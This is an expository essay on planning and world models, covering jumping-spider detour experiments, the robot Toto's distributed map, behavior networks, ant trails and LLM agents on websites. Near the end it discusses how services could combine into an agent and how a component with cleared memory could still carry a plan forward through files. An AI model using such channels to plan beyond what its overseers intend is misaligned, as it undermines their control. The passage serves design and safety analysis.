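*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by long indirect routes. Jumping spiders see exceptionally well, but their brains would fit on the head of a pin. In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) put each *Portia* on a platform 25 centimeters high, from which it could see a dead spider hanging over one of two dishes. A pole and a raised walkway led to each dish. To reach either dish, the *Portia* had to climb down and cross the floor to one of the poles, and it could not see the prey on the way.

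Tarsitano and Jackson used 12 arrangements. In some, the spider had to start by walking away from the prey, or pass the wrong pole to reach the right one. Whichever dish held the prey, most spiders that chose a pole chose the one leading to it. The effect was statistically significant in five of the six pairs of arrangements. In the sixth, too few spiders chose a pole to allow a proper comparison. The researchers looked for a simple rule that would explain the choices, such as always going clockwise, and found none.

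In later experiments, described in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species on an apparatus surrounded by water, which the spiders avoid. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. According to a review of that work, *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020), the experimenters removed the prey once the spider had left its tower, yet 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 the wrong one, a success rate of 94 percent. Each spider had one trial and had never seen the apparatus before, so it could not have learned the route by trial and error.

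In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson (2019) tested whether the spiders take a detour only when they need one. Every trial had a winding walkway to the prey, and half of the trials also had a direct causeway.

| Seen from the tower | Causeway | Took the walkway | Went straight ahead | Left the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 11 | 49 | 9 |
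| Prey | Absent | 38 | 22 | 12 |
| Pieces of leaf | Present | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Pieces of leaf | Absent | 0 | 4 | 21 |

The prey was out of sight by the time the spiders chose, yet both the prey and the causeway strongly affected their choice. The spiders were far from perfect, since 22 went to the water's edge where the causeway would have been. These figures exclude spiders that wandered before choosing, because the researchers wanted to count only choices made on the tower.

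Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* solves the problem in advance with an internal representation. It must store something, because it acts on what it saw several minutes earlier, but it may need to store very little. The whole apparatus is in view from the tower, so *Portia* could follow the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to the start and remember only where the start is. It would then use the world as its own model while choosing, and rely on a single remembered direction afterward.

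One result suggests that the spiders remember more than where to start. In the 1997 experiment, those that had chosen the wrong route gave up much more often than those on the right one, and nearly half of them did so at the top of the first pole, where neither group could see the prey. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how the spiders detected the mistake. A spider that also remembered where the prey was might notice that the walkway ahead led to the wrong place.

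### Four ways to test for a model

These experiments vary whether the cue is present, whether the route is open, where the animal is, and how valuable the goal is, and the robot Herbert would fail all four tests.

| Change | Result in an animal | What Herbert would do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | *Portia* goes to the right walkway after the prey has gone | Stop approaching a can once it was out of view |
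| Block the route | *Portia* takes the walkway when there is no causeway | Find another way only by chance |
| Move the animal | Ants run the distance they had left, from the wrong place | Follow its compass and the nearest walls, with no record of distance |
| Change what the goal is worth | A jumping spider chooses its detour by which prey it prefers | Treat every can alike |

The last result comes from *Evarcha culicivora*, an East African jumping spider that hunts mosquitoes full of blood. Cross and Jackson (2021), in *Odour priming of a mosquito-specialist predator's vision-based detouring decisions*, found that the spider plans detours according to whether a path leads to more or less preferred prey. This is a fairly weak test, because a reflex can also respond more strongly to one kind of prey than to another. A more convincing test would be to make one of two foods worthless while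 both were out of sight, then see whether the animal avoided only the path to that food. The desert ants did something similar when they found feeder A empty and went looking for feeder B.

Passing one test is not enough to show that an animal has a world model. Squirt would pass a simple version of the first test, since it stored the direction of a noise that had stopped, and a robot that added up its wheel movements would make the same mistake as a displaced ant. Blocking a route provides stronger evidence if the animal chooses another before trying the blocked one, as *Portia* did, because an animal that only turned away after bumping into obstacles could not make that choice. However, the spider could see both routes while it decided. A harder test would block the walkway after the spider had set out and could no longer see the prey, leaving open a second route that it had seen only from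 the tower.

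## Whether combining reactive parts produces planning

Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric programmed in Brooks's laboratory around 1990, could handle a test much like this one. A person pressed a button to send it back to a landmark it had passed earlier. If it could not get through, it corrected its map and took another route.

Toto had no central planner. Its program was a network of small machines like those in Allen and Herbert. Herbert also combined dozens of behaviors, yet it could get around a shut door only by chance, so having many parts does not explain the difference.

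*Closed-loop Multi-step Planning* (2024) explains why a single controller is not enough for planning. One of Braitenberg's carts always responds to a stimulus in the same way, such as by turning away from an obstacle, so it cannot arrange a sequence of different steps. In the paper's design, the robot creates a temporary control loop for each object it meets and discards the loop when the object no longer matters. Toto also assigned a new piece of program to each landmark it met, but it kept these pieces and linked them together.

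### A map made of behaviors

The robot Toto had a ring of 12 sonars and a compass. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Mataric, 1990) divides the robot's program into three layers. The lowest is a set of reflexes that together make the robot follow the edges of walls and furniture. The next detects landmarks, such as a wall or a corridor, as the robot moves past them. The third builds and uses a map.

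The map layer starts as a set of identical, unassigned behaviors. When the robot detects a new landmark with enough certainty, one of these behaviors is assigned to it and activates links to the behaviors for neighboring places. The assigned behaviors also track the robot's location. They send their neighbors predictions of what the robot should detect next and compare those predictions with the landmark detector's output.

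Mataric added these abilities in stages. According to Brooks, Toto could build maps and find paths before it had expectations. Adding expectations let it work out where it was after getting lost. Toto then also estimated its rough position by adding up its compass headings over time, which made it less likely to confuse similar places.

When someone chooses a destination, the behavior for that place sends activation to its neighbors, which pass it on. The activation carries an estimate of the distance to the goal. Suppose Toto has mapped five places, with these made-up distances between them:

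- A to B, 3 meters
- B to C, 3 meters
- C to E, 2 meters
- A to D, 6 meters
- D to E, 5 meters

The robot is at A and the goal is E. In each round, every behavior that has a distance sends it to its neighbors. Each neighbor adds the length of the link between them and keeps the smallest total, along with the direction it came from.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 0 |
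| 1 | – | – | 2, toward E | 5, toward E | 0 |
| 2 | 11, toward D | 5, toward C | 2, toward E | 5, toward E | 0 |
| 3 | 8, toward B | 5, toward C | 2, toward E | 5, toward E | 0 |

In round 2, activation has reached A only through D, so the recommended direction at A is toward D. In round 3, a shorter total arrives through B and replaces it. The robot goes to B, where the recommended direction is toward C, and then to C, where it is toward E. The robot has taken the shortest route, although the behavior at A stored only "8, toward B" and no part of the program ever contained the list A, B, C, E.

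In symbols, each place *x* settles on the value

d(x) = min over neighbors *y* of [ ℓ(x, y) + d(y) ]

where ℓ(x, y) is the length of the link from *x* to *y*, and *d* is zero at the goal. Ordinary route-finding programs use the same equation. If the links carried no lengths and each counted as one step, A would choose D, which is on a route of two links instead of three. Mataric's method can find either kind of shortest path, in a time that grows in proportion to the size of the map.

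Now suppose the robot reaches B and finds the way to C blocked. Once the map layer drops that link, the totals for C and D stay at 2 and 5, but A now has 11 through D, and B has 14 through A. The robot turns around and goes through A and D. A robot that only reacted to the obstacle would have had no basis for choosing that direction.

### What the experiments showed

*Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, a later account of Toto, describes more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office. A marker attached to the robot's base drew its path on the one-foot-square floor tiles. In about a third of the trials, sensor noise made the robot follow a wall or other boundary without recognizing it as a landmark.

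These misses leave gaps in the map. If Toto failed to detect C, it would have no behavior there to pass the activation on. It helped that the program did not depend on precise sensors or exact control of position, and that the robot could add a missed landmark on a later pass. Still, perception limited Toto more than route finding did, since finding a path through a handful of linked places is easy.

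Conradt later built a larger decentralized map on the same principle, described in a doctoral thesis (Conradt, 2008). Each place has its own program, which stores information only about its immediate surroundings and direct neighbors, so several places may form a loop without any program recording the loop. Conradt reports that a robot using this method created about 150 of these programs while exploring a whole building floor of 60 by 23 meters.

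### Why Toto planned

Brooks cites the robot Toto as evidence for his claim that robots can have plans and goals without central symbols, though he adds that these plans are not like traditional ones. In an article on integrating behaviors, he claims more generally that such robots contain no planning module, but that an observer can see planning happen in the complete system.

Toto supports the point about the center, because no part of its program held the whole map or a whole route. It is much weaker evidence that planning appears when an engineer combines enough reactions. Each link in Toto's map records which way leads from one place to another. Together the links are a world model in the strict sense, and when A replaces 11 with 8, it compares the predicted lengths of two routes before the robot moves. Without the links, the same behaviors could recognize places but not direct the robot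 to any of them.

Toto was also limited to one kind of task, going to a place it had already visited. If given several destinations at once, it headed for the nearest.

### Effects that a programmer writes down

Around the same time, Pattie Maes, also at MIT, used spreading activation to choose among actions instead of places. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) presents the method as a compromise that reacts quickly but still allows some prediction and planning.

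Each action has its own module, which the programmer describes in much the same form as an entry in Shakey's table of actions. For picking up a board, the conditions are that the board is within reach and the hand is empty. Afterward, the board is in the hand and those two conditions are no longer true.

These descriptions determine the links between modules. Picking up the board makes a condition for sanding it true, so those two modules support each other. Putting the board down would undo that condition, so the sanding module inhibits the module that puts it down. In *Adaptive Action Selection*, Maes (1991) explains that what the robot senses activates the modules whose conditions hold, while its goals activate the modules that would achieve them.

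Suppose the goal of sanding the board has a strength of 40, the sensors contribute 20 to picking it up, and each module passes half its activation along its link. After one round, the two modules have these levels:

| Module | From sensors | From goal | From the other module | Total | Can it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up board | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Sand board | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 | No, the hand is empty |

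If the threshold for acting is 30, the robot picks up the board. Sanding has more activation but cannot run until the robot is holding the board. A higher threshold makes the robot slower but lets activation spread through more links before the robot acts. Maes also built a second network of the same kind to monitor the first and adjust settings such as the threshold while it ran.

Maes says that the network considers the effects of a sequence of actions before starting it, which is partly right. The board's usefulness for sanding did influence the decision to pick it up, and that influence depended on a stored description of what picking it up would do. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, used such descriptions to work out the state after each step of a plan. But this network only adds up numbers, so it can favor an action without predicting the state that two actions in a row would produce.

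*Pronomes in Behavior Nets* (Rhodes, 1995) gives an example of how a behavior network can fail. To put a ball in a box, a robot must be holding the ball and be near the box. The network may send the robot to the box first and then away to fetch the ball, so it is no longer near the box. Depending on the details, the robot may go back to the box without the ball and get caught in a loop.

Rhodes also found that the network performed poorly when an action failed to have its listed effect. It kept no record of past actions, so it might repeat the failed one forever. Settings that made it less persistent could cause it to switch back and forth between two solutions without finishing either. This rarely mattered in short tasks, but it became a problem when a goal was five or ten steps away.

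The number of modules also grows quickly. A robot with 50 tools might need 150 modules, with separate ones for finding, approaching and grasping each tool. Rhodes reduced the number by adding a slot that holds whichever tool the robot currently needs. The robot would then need 53 modules: one per tool to fill the slot, and three general ones that act on whatever is in it. The slot is a small memory that all the modules share. It let the network use far fewer modules but did not improve its predictions.

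Both Toto and Maes's network get their foresight from stored descriptions of what actions lead to. Toto collected its descriptions by driving around, so it could correct them when a route closed. A programmer wrote the descriptions in Maes's network, and they would not change if picking up a board stopped working. Maes allowed that a robot might learn such descriptions from experience, but combining modules does not supply them.

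### How ants find the shorter branch

A colony of ants can find a short route without storing an internal model of the world. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues (1989) connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that split into two branches of different lengths. Argentine ants leave a scent trail in both directions and tend to take the branch with the stronger scent. At first the ants used both branches about equally. In most trials where one branch was twice as long as the other, most of the traffic was on the short branch within minutes.

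The short branch wins because ants that take it return sooner, and so mark it again sooner. Deneubourg and colleagues found that a simple formula described the ants' choices on a bridge with two equal branches. If *S* ants have already used one branch and *L* the other, the probability that the next ant takes the first is roughly

(20 + *S*)² / [ (20 + *S*)² + (20 + *L*)² ]

Suppose ten ants start along each branch of an unequal bridge. By the time the ten on the long branch reach the food, the other ten are already on their way back along the short one, so the short branch has 20 sets of marks and the long one has 10. The formula gives the next ant a 64 percent chance of taking the short branch. Each ant that takes it adds marks that make the next ant more likely to do the same, so the small early lead grows. When the counts reach 100 and 20, the chance is 90 percent.

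The same effect can keep the colony on a longer path. In another version of the experiment, the researchers offered only the long branch at first and opened the short one after half an hour. Most of the ants kept using the long branch. If 180 ants have marked the long branch and none the short one, the formula gives the next ant only a 1 percent chance of choosing the short branch. The few ants that try it do not leave enough scent to attract the rest.

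Toto, by contrast, would change its route after a single trip along a new shortcut. If it once drove from A to E through a new passage 4 meters long, its map would gain a link of that length, and the next activation from E would reach A with a total of 4 instead of 8.

The colony does search, in that it tries both branches by making real trips and ends up with the better one, but no ant compares the two lengths. The scent records how many ants have passed, which makes it a memory of the past on Gat's scale. The trail contains no prediction of where an untried branch leads.

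Engineers have turned the same process into a planning method. In ant colony optimization, which Marco Dorigo and colleagues developed in the early 1990s, a program sends simulated ants over a map of, say, delivery routes, and simulated scent builds up on the shorter ones. The simulated ants follow rules close to those of real ants, but their trips take place inside a model, so the program compares predicted results before a truck sets out.

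### Memory outside the machine

The scent trail is in the colony's surroundings but serves the same purpose as internal memory. The can in Herbert's hand also served this purpose, on a smaller scale. Brooks explains that the robot's program stored nothing for longer than three seconds, but its rules for which way to turn at a doorway depended on how far apart its fingers were. Holding a can therefore switched the robot from the rules for going out to the rules for returning.

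A machine that can leave marks and read them later can do things its fixed program could not do alone. Suppose a robot rolls along a corridor of red tiles followed by green tiles and has to report whether there are equally many of each. A controller with 16 states and no other memory will fail if the corridor is long enough, because two different numbers of red tiles must leave it in the same state, and from then on it will treat them alike.

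If the robot pulls a bucket and has a supply of pebbles, the problem is easy. It drops in a pebble at each red tile and takes one out at each green tile. The numbers of red and green tiles are equal if the bucket becomes empty exactly at the last tile. The controller needs to respond only to the tile's color and whether the bucket is empty, and the count can be as large as the bucket allows.

In 1936, Alan Turing showed that a single fixed controller that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape can carry out any computation that any machine can. The controller can be very small. In 1962, Marvin Minsky described one with seven states and four symbols, which needs at most 28 rules. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved a similar result for a language model, a network trained to predict text. Combined with a simple program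 that let it read from and write to an external memory, the model could simulate a universal Turing machine without any change to its internal settings.

Brooks notes that his own networks are also equivalent to a Turing machine in principle, though this is true only if they have unlimited storage. Ten machines with 16 states each have a finite number of combined states, about a trillion. He adds that building general data structures out of these networks would hardly be in the spirit of the approach.

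These results establish what is possible, but they do not imply that any particular machine with a notebook will plan. That depends on what the machine writes and how it uses what it has written. The pebbles in the bucket recorded a count and the scent on the bridge recorded traffic, but neither the robot nor the ants used these records to predict what would happen next. A machine could use the same storage to write down possible actions and their likely results, then choose among them.

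### Many services, one plan

Similar questions arise about AI software built from separate components. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. It could consist of many services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or testing a design. Together they could cover any task people want done, including developing new services.

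One worry about this proposal is that the services may act as an agent together even if none of them does alone. For example, one service might suggest actions, another predict their results, a third rank those results and a fourth carry out the action with the best one. If the fourth service's output goes back to the first, the loop can continue without a person. Drexler accepts that people could build agents out of services, but argues that they do not have to and that they can keep the important decisions for themselves.

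Toto's behaviors planned together because they exchanged information about where actions would lead, which suggests looking for a similar exchange among the services. Services that only pass finished documents along a line do not plan, however many there are, but a set that includes a predictor and a way to compare predictions does, much as a three-layer robot plans when it uses its deliberator. The theorem about general agents also applies to the whole set. If the services together reliably achieve enough goals that take many steps, someone could recover a world model from their choices, even if no single service contains one.

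A component that keeps nothing between calls may still be able to plan. A language model is often such a component, and it may look ahead during a single call. Its weights don't change as people use it, and it handles each request afresh unless a surrounding program sends it the earlier text again.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) found an example of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that produces text roughly one word at a time. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it" and examined its internal activity as it wrote a rhyming line. The new line ended in "rabbit", and activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" had appeared before its first word, rather than only when the model reached the rhyme.

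The researchers then changed that activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The intended last word therefore affected the words before it, which is good evidence that the model chose that word in advance and wrote toward it. This is weaker evidence of planning in the strict sense, because two active candidates do not show that the model compared the lines each would lead to.

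An engineer who wants to prevent long-term planning therefore has to consider both memory and lookahead. Clearing a component's memory between calls stops it from carrying a plan over by itself, but it can still plan within a call. If it can write to a file that a later call will read, it can also pass on a plan that way.

### Files as the world's own model

Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued in the 1990s that operating systems and databases are real environments too. Researchers could study complete agents there more cheaply than with robots, and without first solving the problems of vision and movement. Etzioni called such programs softbots, short for software robots. His group at the University of Washington was building one for UNIX.

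In some ways, Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model suits software better than robots. A sonar reading of a wall may be wrong, but a command that lists the files in a folder normally returns exactly what is there. A program can therefore check again whether a file exists instead of relying on an old record. Files can also hold the results of earlier work, so one component can continue where another stopped without a direct message, just as Herbert's arm responded to what the wheels were doing.

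Looking again has limits even for a softbot. Another program may change a file after the softbot reads it but before it acts, and most of what the softbot might need is out of view, on other machines or in folders it has not opened. Etzioni reports that work on the UNIX softbot led his group to study planning with incomplete information and ways of alternating between planning and acting. Shakey's builders would have recognized these problems, which arose even though the softbot had no noisy sensors.

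The greatest difficulty is that a program can read only the current state of a file system. A reactive program that has to free up disk space could delete the largest file, check the free space and repeat until there is enough. This works unless the largest file is the only copy of a customer database. The next reading will show that the file is gone, but by then the program cannot undo the deletion.

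Small risks of this kind add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 1 percent chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of completing all of them without one is about 82 percent. A predictive check that prevented four out of five such mistakes would raise that chance to about 96 percent. If every mistake can be easily undone, the check may not be worth doing.

Engineers can therefore reduce the need for prediction by making actions reversible. A program can move files to a trash folder before deleting them, or a database can hold back a group of changes until someone confirms them. A program can also try the whole job on a copy of the data first, and the copy serves as a model in the strict sense, as the drawing did for Clark's barn builder.

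Yu Gu and colleagues (2025) compared these options directly in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, using OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o to operate websites. In the reactive version, the model looked at a page and chose the next click. In the other version, it listed several possible actions, described the probable result of each, scored the descriptions and took the action with the best score. On a set of tasks involving copies of shopping sites, classified advertisements and a forum, the second version succeeded about 24 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for the reactive version.

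Newer models do far better than either figure, but the difference is informative because both versions used the same model. In the second version, some calls predicted results and others compared them. That version also used more computing, so the gain may not come entirely from prediction.

A third method did slightly better, at about 26 percent. It tried actions on the site itself and went back when they led nowhere, which is closer to how the ants explored their bridge. This was safe because the researchers could reset the copied sites, but on a real shopping site the method might place an order while trying actions.
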